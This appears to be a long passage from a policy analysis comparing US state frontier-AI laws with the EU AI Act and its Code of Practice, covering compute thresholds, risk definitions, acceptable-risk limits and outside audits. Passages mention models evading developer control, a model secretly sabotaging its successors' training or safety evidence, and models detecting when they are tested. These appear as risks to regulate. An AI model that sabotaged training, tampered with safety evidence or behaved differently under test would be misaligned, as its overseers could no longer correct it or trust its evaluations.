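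In the EU, a company that modifies another provider's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 9 × 10^25 model, the limit would be 3 × 10^25, so the company that added 5 × 10^25 would be a provider. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

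A new provider's basic duties cover only what it changed. For example, it must document its own training data but not the original company's. But if the model has systemic risk, the new provider must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

Under the one-third rule, the great majority of businesses that adapt models do not become their providers, as the Commission intended. But the rule is based only on the compute used to change a model, and changes that use little compute can be dangerous. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes far less than a third of its original compute, so a company could remove a model's main safeguard without becoming its provider.

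The rule does not apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that when a provider develops its own model further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, however much computing power the provider adds. The provider therefore stays responsible for it.

### Extra time for older models in the EU

If a model was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act. The provider does not have to retrain the model, or make it "unlearn" data, if it can show that this is technically or economically unfeasible.

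If a provider's later training never creates a new model, a company could argue that a product it updated in 2026 is still the model it released in early 2025, so the concession gives it until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The argument would not much help a company that trains a new model from scratch every few months, because it would have to comply with the Act from the day it released each one.

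California's SB 53 has no equivalent grace period. A large developer's safety framework must cover all of its frontier models, though the developer needs a transparency report only for new or substantially modified ones.

### Open-weight models and Chinese developers

The state laws do not exempt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. SB 53's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so it covers publishing the weights. The EU's documentation exemption covers open models without systemic risk only if their licence is free. A licence that bans commercial use or requires large companies to pay, for instance, does not qualify.

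These rules matter most for Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which publish the weights of leading models. The rules formally cover them. Crowell & Moring read the state laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which includes effectively every major developer. The Chinese technology company Alibaba has far more than $500 million in revenue, so it would owe the heavier duties for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

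The laws are harder to apply when an American business downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers. The business is only a user, and the duties fall on a developer that may have no office or staff in the United States. The EU tries to avoid this problem by requiring providers based elsewhere to appoint a representative in the EU before they release a model. Providers of open models are exempt from this requirement unless the model has systemic risk.

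A provider can also prohibit use of its model in the EU. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes the provider. The AI Office then has a company it can regulate, but that company may not be able to do what the Office needs. It can test the finished model it downloaded and add safeguards, but it can't document training it took no part in.

### Rich companies with little revenue

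The revenue test in the state laws measures a company's sales, so a start-up that had raised several billion dollars from investors but had nothing to sell would have only the lighter duties, even if it trained one of the largest models in the world. It would not need a safety framework or have to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. These summaries would be especially useful from a company that used its models only for its own research.

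The revenue test also applies with a delay, so a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in March becomes a large frontier developer only the following January. Because new models appear every few months in this industry, the company could release several before the heavier duties begin.

A spending test would avoid both problems. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that, regardless of compute, covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Companies know what they spend as they spend it, and a company that can afford $100 million for AI can also afford to write a safety framework. But a spending test could also cover many companies that are far from the frontier.

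The EU AI Act has no revenue test, so its duties apply to a start-up as soon as it puts a large enough model on the market. It is less clear how far the Act applies to models that a company never releases.

### Can a state regulate developers elsewhere?

The state laws differ in geographical reach. New York's covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The New York State Senate's text also exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research. The Illinois General Assembly's text puts a similar geographical limit on the ownership disclosure, but not on the other main duties. California's SB 53 has no express geographical limit, so it may apply outside the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

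The legal risk comes from the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power to regulate trade between the states. It bars states from discriminating against that trade or burdening it excessively. MultiState suggests that New York's geographical limit could help the RAISE Act survive a challenge under this doctrine.

California may need the protection less because it is home to some of the largest AI companies, and a state's power to regulate businesses within its borders is well established. New York and Illinois have to rely more on the fact that people there use the models. That is a normal basis for regulating a product, but it is less clear that it lets a state demand reports on a model that a company uses only internally, in another state.

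### Is compute still a good test?

Compute's chief advantage over the main alternatives is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) nonetheless favoured a broader approach, with factors including a model's performance on benchmarks and its number of commercial users, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, writes that the report, like Newsom, objected to regulating models by size alone.

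Benchmark scores and user numbers are closer to what the public cares about, but a company learns a model's scores only after training at least part of it, and its number of users only after release. A law based on these measures alone would apply too late to address dangers that arise during training and internal use. They work better as additions to a compute threshold than as replacements for it.

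There is a strong case for adding something to a fixed compute threshold, because the threshold doesn't account for improvements in efficiency. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. Two years later, a model as capable as the one trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations would need only about 2.8 × 10^25. It would be just as dangerous, but the state laws would no longer cover it. The EU's rules still would, but after another two years an equally capable model would fall below their 10^25 threshold too.

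A capable model can also fall below the threshold if it is made by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the final Act does not, according to MultiState. California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation may then be needed.

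A threshold based on training also doesn't count the computing power a model uses when it runs. Thousands of copies of a model working on a problem for a week may achieve far more than one copy could in a minute, but running more copies doesn't change whether the model meets the threshold. In November 2026, experts advising Newsom recommended making developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Disclosure would show the state how much computing power goes to one of the most important uses of running models, but it would not by itself bring more models under the law.

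Safety frameworks can avoid these problems because companies usually base them on what a model can do. For example, OpenAI's threshold for dangerous hacking ability would apply to a small model as well as a large one. But a framework binds only the company that wrote it, so it offers no protection against a capable model from a company without a framework.

The EU has the better design because it combines a low threshold with a right of reply and a power to designate smaller models. This lets the Commission exempt models the threshold wrongly covers and add ones it misses, without new legislation. But someone has to notice a dangerous small model before the Commission can designate it, and its provider may not know in advance that the heavier duties will apply.

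### Will the thresholds change?

The California Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, and the first review is due by 1 January 2027. It collected public comments until June 2026. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the tests are, and whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. A test based on compute is simple and lets companies know in advance, but it is hard to verify because outsiders can usually only estimate how much compute a company has used.

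The law also directs the department to aim for a definition of large developers that covers "well-resourced" companies. This gives it good reason to question the revenue test, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors is plainly well-resourced even if its revenue is low. But the department can only recommend a change, which the legislature would have to enact.

Proposals from Newsom's advisers may lead California's legislature to cover more companies. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the proposals, which include baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that wording would extend the rules far beyond frontier developers, although the summary gives no legal definition of an AI company. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.

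If California changed its definition, the definitions in New York and Illinois would not automatically change, so the three states could lose the common definition that now makes it easier for companies to comply. The Reason Foundation recommends that states keep their definitions aligned by following the same national and international standards.

In the EU, the Commission must adjust the compute threshold when technological developments make it necessary. Its guidance still gives 10^25.

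## Which dangers count, and how much risk may a company accept?

The state laws cover only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The EU's definition is broader and has no minimum number of victims. In every regime, the company is the first to judge how much risk is acceptable. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to set their criteria in advance and hold back a model that fails them, but the state laws do not.

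### What makes a risk catastrophic in the state laws

A danger is a catastrophic risk under SB 53 only if it meets all six of these conditions, which come from the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025):

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. It comes from a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
3. The company's activity would materially contribute to the harm, though it need not be the only cause.
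4. The harm consists of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of property damage or loss exceeding $1 billion.
5. The harm arises from a single incident.
6. In that incident, the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

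The meaning of "material" is very open to argument because SB 53 attaches no probability to it. Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model will help someone release a pathogen that kills 10,000 people. That averages ten deaths a year, and most people would call the risk material. If the chance were 1 in a million, the average would be one death a century, and the company could plausibly call the risk immaterial. The company has to decide for itself which risks are material, and a court might later disagree.

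Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 41 would be large enough. Property includes intangible property, which could cover destroyed data. A fall in share value does not count, so if a cyberattack did $200 million of damage and also cut the victim's stock market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count. This is sensible because share prices fall for many reasons. A long power cut could cost businesses billions in lost sales, and it is unclear whether those would count as a loss of "property".

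The definition covers hacking much more narrowly than weapons. A model that gives expert help with a pathogen to a terrorist can meet the sixth condition even though a person is in charge, but a model that helps a criminal gang shut down hospitals probably does not, because a cyberattack counts only if it happens without meaningful human oversight. The attorney general could argue that a gang that tricked the model past its safeguards had made it evade its developer's control, but the wording seems to describe a model that escapes control by itself. This is a serious omission, since criminals and state-linked groups already use AI to assist their attacks, according to Bengio and colleagues.

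### Forty small attacks

The single-incident condition excludes harm that is large only in total. If a model helped 40 unconnected people make chemical weapons and each of them killed two people, the model would have contributed to 80 deaths, but no single incident would come close to the threshold. Likewise, if a model carried out 200 separate thefts of $10 million each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but no single theft would reach $1 billion.

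SB 53 does not define "incident", so it is harder to classify connected events as one incident or several. If an engineered virus spread for a year and killed thousands, its release and spread would naturally be treated as one incident. A court could probably treat the damage from one malicious program to 500 companies the same way. It might treat a series of poisonings by one group over several months as either one incident or several.

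The 40 attacks would still matter as evidence. Because the law defines a risk, a company must take it into account even if nobody has died. A model that has helped 40 people make a chemical weapon might help another person use one in a crowded station, and the company could hardly call that danger unforeseeable. But if each crime can only be small, the danger stays outside the definition, however many crimes the model assists.

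The condition is meant to keep a law about disasters from covering every crime in which someone used a chatbot, since the police and courts already deal with small crimes. But one model can help thousands of people at once, which no human expert could do, so one likely way for AI to cause serious harm is through many small incidents that add up. Legislators could cover this by also counting similar incidents over a year, though it would be hard to find out which ones involved the same model.

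### What the state laws exclude

SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk from the definition, even if they meet all the conditions.

The first exclusion covers information that anyone can get in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A company would not be responsible for a fact in every chemistry textbook. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model collects facts from dozens of papers and arranges them into instructions. Each fact may be public, but the instructions may not exist anywhere else, and a beginner would find them much more useful than the separate facts. A company cannot rely on the exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. This is a good rule, because otherwise each company could use the others' models as an excuse and none would be responsible.

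The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military operation would not count even if it killed many people. Finally, it excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. For example, if a hospital's scheduling program failed and the model in it had only been drafting emails, any resulting harm would not count.

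New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk the same way as California. The texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly repeat California's thresholds, its list of what the model must do, all three exclusions and the rule on share prices. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also finds that the New York and California definitions match. A company can therefore use one assessment of catastrophic risk in all three states, but all three definitions have the same single-incident gap.

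California uses a second, slightly wider definition of catastrophic risk for whistleblowers. It refers to foundation models instead of frontier models, so an employee of a frontier developer can be protected when reporting a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models. Illinois uses only the narrower definition.

### What the EU means by systemic risk

The AI Act defines a systemic risk by three features, according to the European Commission's *Article 3*. The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread at scale through the companies and products that depend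 on the models.

This definition could cover the 40 chemical attacks, because it does not require the harm to come from a single incident or to kill a minimum number of people. It could also cover harm that kills nobody, such as interference in an election. Recital 110, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the Act, gives examples including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and a chain reaction that affects an entire city.

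The EU definition is also much vaguer than California's. It is harder for a company to judge whether an effect on society is significant than whether a harm meets California's threshold of 50 casualties. The EU definition also depends on the most advanced models, so its scope changes as they improve. Suppose a model released in 2026 can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and by 2028 the leading models are far more capable. The provider could argue that the older model's risk is no longer specific to the most advanced capabilities, although the pathogen would be just as deadly. California's definition does not have this problem, because its thresholds for harm are fixed.

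The Code of Practice makes the EU definition easier to apply by naming four risks that every signatory must assess:

| Danger | State laws | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Enabling attacks or accidents |
| Hacking | Cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including by making them easier for people |
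| Loss of control | A model evades its developer's or user's control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Harmful manipulation | Not covered as such | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |
| Other serious crimes | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight | Not named separately |
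| Other dangers | Not covered | The company must look for them |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | None |

The rules differ most clearly on harmful manipulation. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content at influencing people in experiments, and a model can hold millions of conversations at once. But manipulation is hard to separate from ordinary persuasion, and an American state that tried to regulate it could face free-speech challenges. The state laws would still cover a model that, acting without supervision, defrauded people of more than $1 billion in one incident.

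To find other risks, a signatory starts by listing possible dangers. The text from the Future of Life Institute gives examples the company must draw on, including public mental health, privacy, the environment and the concentration of power. The company must also consider past incidents, near misses and any relevant warnings from the AI Office. It then decides which dangers meet the legal definition, considering factors such as how fast the harm could happen and whether anyone could reverse it. A company could conclude from this process that only the four named risks apply, but it must describe the process to the AI Office, which can ask why it left something out.

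### The dangers companies choose for themselves

Companies' safety frameworks and the laws overlap most on weapons and hacking. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks they studied tended to focus on a few risk categories chosen in advance, including these two. OpenAI's framework, for example, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

Anthropic sets two thresholds for a model's ability to help with chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The distinction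 is useful because a filter that stops an amateur may not stop a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs. The state laws have only one category, "expert-level assistance".

Anthropic also includes sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily. Its main concern is a model inside an AI company that secretly changes how its successors are trained, or tampers with the evidence about their safety, making a later global catastrophe much more likely. The state laws are hard to apply to this case because the sabotage itself might injure nobody, and the disaster could come years later from a different model. A company could argue that the two events are not a single incident, although the attorney general could reply that the first model had evaded control and materially contributed to the result.

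Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" differently in its framework, where it refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the basic stability of global systems. The company says it does not adopt the definition in SB 53 or any other statute. An attack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under California's SB 53 but might not be under Anthropic's policy. This is a legitimate reason for the company to have a separate document for SB 53. When a company reports that catastrophic risk is low, readers therefore need to check which definition it is using.

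### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The state laws require a large developer to describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the point at which a model could help someone build a weapon. Under SB 53, the developer may choose these thresholds itself. The laws don't require it to state how much risk it will accept, meaning how likely an attack can be, with all safeguards in place, before the company has to stop.

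SB 53 requires a developer to hold back a dangerous model only if the developer has promised to do so in its own framework. California's legislators wrote in their findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but they did not make this a duty. New York dropped its original bill's ban on unreasonable risk.

Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to developing, releasing or using a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". This passage doesn't specify who decides, but the rest of the Code makes clear that the company does, and that it must justify its judgement to the AI Office. If the company can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must act before they do.

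The Code requires a company's criteria to set measurable levels for each of the four named risks, based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. The company must justify why these levels keep each risk acceptable and why the overall risk is acceptable too, so it cannot approve several moderate risks separately without considering their combined risk.

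The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. Suppose a company sets a dangerous level at 50% on a test of laboratory skills and its model scores 40%. If earlier tests had underestimated similar models by up to 15 percentage points, the true figure could be 55%, so the company should treat the model as having reached the dangerous level. Under the Code, the company chooses the size of the margin and must describe it to the AI Office.

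| Regime | Who judges the risk | Must the company state its limit in advance? | Must it hold back a model that exceeds the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | The company | No, only its thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Only if its own framework requires it |
| AI Act without the Code | The company, subject to challenge by the AI Office | The Act sets no specific rule | No express rule, but it must mitigate the risk |
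| Code of Practice | The company, which must justify its judgement to the AI Office | Yes, as criteria that it writes itself | Yes |
| Anthropic's framework | The company, with outside review in some cases | It states capability thresholds, but no numerical limit on risk | Only in certain situations that depend on competitors |

The Code is the strictest of these, but each company writes its own criteria and assessment, so the rule will change a company's decision only if the AI Office is ready to object.

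### Should governments set a number?

None of these laws sets a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe. Other industries have come much closer to setting one. Aviation regulators, for example, expect any single fault that could destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which in practice means about once in a billion flight hours.

One argument for a similar limit on AI is that the public bears most of the risk but has no say in how much a company accepts. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state explicit limits, though they do not ask governments to set them. They argue that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it chooses its safeguards, and that outsiders cannot see that level unless the company states it. They also argue that when a limit is written down, outsiders can easily tell if the company relaxes it.

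Only a government can limit the combined risk from all companies' models. Suppose every company kept the yearly chance that each of its models would contribute to a catastrophe to 1 in 10,000. With 200 such models in use, and if the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 2% a year and 18% over ten years. No company would be responsible for that combined risk, and each could truthfully describe its own as tiny.

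The main argument against setting a numerical risk limit in law is that nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to tell whether a company has met it. Engineers can test an aircraft part thousands of times and record how often it fails, but the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack depends on who wants to carry one out, what else they need and how they respond to safeguards. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described risk management for AI as immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks". Bengio and colleagues also warn that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good test results may not predict how a model will behave in use.

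A legal limit on risk could also make the estimates worse. If a company had to show a risk below 1 in 10,000 before releasing a model, it would have a strong incentive to choose whichever method produced a low enough estimate, and officials would have little evidence to challenge it.

Anthropic proposes requiring a strong argument for safety instead of a number. The argument might show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. For example, when OpenAI could no longer rely on Astra's lack of hacking ability, it had to rely on its safeguards and the model's behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good assessment, so it thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate, possibly through national regulation.

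A binding numerical limit on risk would be premature, but uncertainty is a poor reason for companies not to state their own limits. A law could require each company to publish the greatest risk it would accept and to estimate each new model's risk before release. The first estimates would be rough, but outsiders could compare them between companies, add them up, and see whether a company raised its limit just before releasing a model that would have exceeded the old one.

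### Gradual harm and concentrated power

The state definition works best for sudden disasters and poorly for harm that builds up slowly. Bengio and colleagues count effects on jobs and human autonomy among the main risks of general-purpose AI. (They call these "systemic risks", but not in the AI Act's sense.) If AI left millions of people out of work or made them worse at thinking for themselves, there would be no single incident for a state to identify. The Code could cover some of these effects as risks to society as a whole if they were specific to the most capable models.

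Other laws can reasonably cover much of this. An AI company's safety framework is a poor tool for dealing with unemployment, which governments can address through taxes, benefits and training. The omission matters more for gradual harm that a developer could prevent by changing its model, such as damage to the mental health of many users.

Concentration of power is a harder problem. A small group might use very capable AI to dominate an economy or a government without a weapon, a cyberattack or any loss of control. The state definition would not cover this, because the model would be doing what its owners wanted. The exclusion for lawful federal activity would also rule out many cases involving the federal government.

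The Code mentions the concentration of power only as an example for companies to consider when they look for further risks. A company would therefore have to judge whether its own success was dangerous. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are more direct. At the highest level of capability, they call for internal controls strong enough to restrict even a company's chief executive. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

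### AI that automates AI research

Automated AI research is the most urgent danger that the state laws do not name. A model that designs better models could cause harm indirectly, by bringing on the other dangers before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's threshold covers automated research in any field where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now the company tests only for AI research, partly because models are already good at it and partly because it could speed up research in the other fields.

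Under SB 53, a company would have to consider automated research only as a possible cause of another danger. If the company could foresee that faster research would produce a model likely to evade control and kill more than 50 people, the law's definition of catastrophic risk might apply. But each step between the research and the deaths makes it easier for the company to argue that the harm is not foreseeable, or that it would come from a future model. This gap matters because Anthropic told investors in 2026 that it had met its own threshold for automating AI research.

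The EU's rules address the subject more directly. *Recital 110* mentions the risk of models training other models. The Code requires every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control, and it lists the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models as a possible cause. Each signatory's model report must describe how the signatory uses the model to develop, oversee or test other models, and the signatory's development plans must cover any use of other AI. The AI Office could therefore learn that a company was handing over its research to its models before the results reached the public.

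Adding automated research to the state definition would not be simple. The existing thresholds are based on deaths and damage, and Anthropic has struggled to decide when a model crosses even a threshold written for automated research. A separate reporting duty would be more practical. A large developer could tell the state how much of its research its models do and how fast that share is growing, without having to show that a disaster would follow.

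## Who outside the company checks its claims?

Outsiders already test many frontier models, mostly because the developers invite them. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to use outside testers, with two exceptions. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028, but the auditor will check whether a company followed its own rules. A company can follow those rules and still release a dangerous model. California and New York require neither outside tests nor audits.

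### Testing a model and auditing a company

A tester examines the model, for example by putting it in a sealed-off computer to see whether it can hack its way out. An auditor examines the company by comparing its safety framework with its records. The auditor might check that staff ran every test the company promised in the framework and that the right committee approved the release.

A company can follow its own safety rules and still release a dangerous model. For example, its framework might require a test of hacking ability before every release, and a committee's approval for any model that scores above 50%. If a model scores 80% and the committee approves it with weak safeguards, the company has followed its rules but released a dangerous model. A second company that skips its required test fails the audit even if its model turns out to be harmless. According to WTOP, Scott Wisor of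 the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois Act, said a company could also comply with the Act and still release a dangerous model. As a next step, Wisor wants outside evaluators to judge whether models are ready for release.

| Regime | Outside tests of the model | Outside audit of the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Not required; the company describes how it uses outsiders | Not required |
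| RAISE Act (New York) | Not required; the company describes how it uses outsiders | Not required |
| Illinois Act | Not required; the company describes how it uses outsiders | Every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act without the Code | Testing required, but the company may do it itself | Not required; the AI Office supervises |
| Code of Practice | Required, with two exceptions | No yearly audit; the AI Office checks whether signatories follow the Code |

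A company that truthfully reported using no outside evaluators would comply with SB 53, unless its framework had promised otherwise.

### Does New York require an audit?

Sources disagree on whether New York requires an outside audit. WTOP reported that the state requires a single independent audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it. But *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the Illinois Act of that name as the only AI law in the United States that requires an outside audit.

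The text of New York's RAISE Act supports the lawyers' reading. None of the ten section headings in the New York State Senate's listing of the act mentions audits. In the full text of the amendments, also from the Senate, the duties concerning outsiders match those in California's law, and a missing audit is not among the grounds on which the attorney general can seek a penalty.

The confusion probably comes from earlier versions of the law. The bill as introduced would have required outside auditors, according to MultiState. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* described a yearly audit in the law as first signed and warned that the planned amendments might remove it. The amendments did remove the audit requirement.

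Senator Gounardes introduced a bill in May 2026 to add yearly outside verification to New York's law, which suggests that the law doesn't already require it. The bill is more demanding than the Illinois Act in several ways (New York State Senate, 2026). The verifier would have to identify where a company's framework was too unclear to check, judge whether the company's redactions were legitimate, and compare the company's public statements with the verifier's own findings. From 2029, companies could hire only state-accredited verifiers.

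### The Illinois audit

Illinois legislators passed the audit requirement by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The audit covers one section of the Act, which contains the duties on safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, honest statements and redactions. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), refers more broadly to compliance with the Act's obligations, but the duty to report incidents is in a separate section that the audit does not cover. An auditor would still look at how a company handles incidents, because the company's safety framework must cover them.

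The Illinois General Assembly's text requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result.

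The company must provide all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the Act. It may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and make the auditor read the materials on its premises, which is reasonable for documents that might explain how to steal a model. The Act refers only to "materials", so it is unclear whether an auditor could insist on interviewing staff or trying out the model.

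The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", a phrase the Act does not define. A company that finished one round of tests three days late, as Anthropic once did, would probably pass, but one that released a model without the review its framework required probably would not. In the report, the auditor must explain any material deviation, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. Stelling and colleagues found most companies' frameworks weak on this kind of governance, so audits may have the most effect there.

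Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. Yet the Act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some. The company must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, so it should still exist if the attorney general investigates.

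### California's two laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for AI auditors but do not require any company to hire one. The final text of SB 813 expressly leaves companies free to develop and release AI without an audit (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Readers could wrongly infer from the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the laws make audits mandatory.

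SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organisation" for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for this status, decide how auditors can apply, and set procedures for suspending or removing auditors. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

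Each organisation that gains the status must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding or governance. The report does not have to include the organisation's findings about any particular company, so the public could learn how a verifier works without learning whether a model passed.

An earlier version of the bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), would have protected a company from civil claims over harm caused by a model that one of these verifiers had certified. Under the final law, an audit counts as relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. This is an improvement, because immunity would have encouraged companies to look for the most lenient verifier.

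AB 1405 regulates auditors more broadly. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out the audits the law covers. They must give the company a signed report and avoid interests that could impair their independence, and they may not punish employees for whistleblowing. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules.

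SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can design a pathogen does not obviously fit that definition, so registration may do little to regulate the people who test models for dangerous capabilities.

Hiring a verifier remains voluntary in California. But if a company promises in its SB 53 framework to have a verification organisation assess every new model, it breaks the law by releasing one without that assessment. This gives cautious companies a reason to leave the promise out.

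### Outside testing under the Code of Practice

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must have independent outside evaluators assess models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and adequate information security.

The first exception is for a model that is at least as safe, on the risk in question, as one the company has already assessed. The company doesn't have to repeat the evaluation for every minor release, but it makes the comparison itself. The second exception applies if the company has searched early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so companies could use this exception often, and the AI Office will have to judge whether each search was serious.

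The Code also requires signatories to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need the latter because testers whose requests are all refused learn how good the safeguards are, but not what the model could do if someone got around them. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish their findings.

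The AI Office also plans to run its own tests, using the Commission's legal power to evaluate models. In 2025 the Commission issued a tender worth about €9 million for help assessing dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. That is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model, so the AI Office will probably have to choose a few models and dangers to test in depth.

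### Who tests models by invitation?

Most outside testing still depends on voluntary agreements with companies. The regular testers include the nonprofit METR, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) report in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that all four have expanded their access to models before release.

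METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows that a reviewer can disagree with the company that invited it. But access can be brief. METR had six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI later fired the researcher who had been METR's main technical contact.

Government institutes have an advantage over nonprofits because they can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and don't need AI companies' goodwill to stay funded. But the UK institute cannot force a company to hand over a model, and governments can change what their institutes work on. Seth and Sankarapu note that in 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States replaced its AI Safety Institute with a Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

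A newer idea is to place evaluators inside the company, which Amodei has proposed and Newsom has asked experts to consider. An embedded evaluator could notice a problem as it developed, even in a model the company uses only internally, whereas an auditor might read about it months later. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may start to see things as the company does. American bank regulators have long faced this problem with the examiners they station inside the largest banks.

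Anthropic has proposed making outside evaluation mandatory. Its June 2026 plan, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would give an evaluator the unredacted risk report, the company's most capable models and reasonable answers to questions. The evaluator would publish a review of whether the report was rigorous and its redactions appropriate, and would note any disagreements. The company could generally not restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information. This evaluation would cover much more than the Illinois audit, because the evaluator would judge the risk itself.

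### Would auditors be making subjective judgements?

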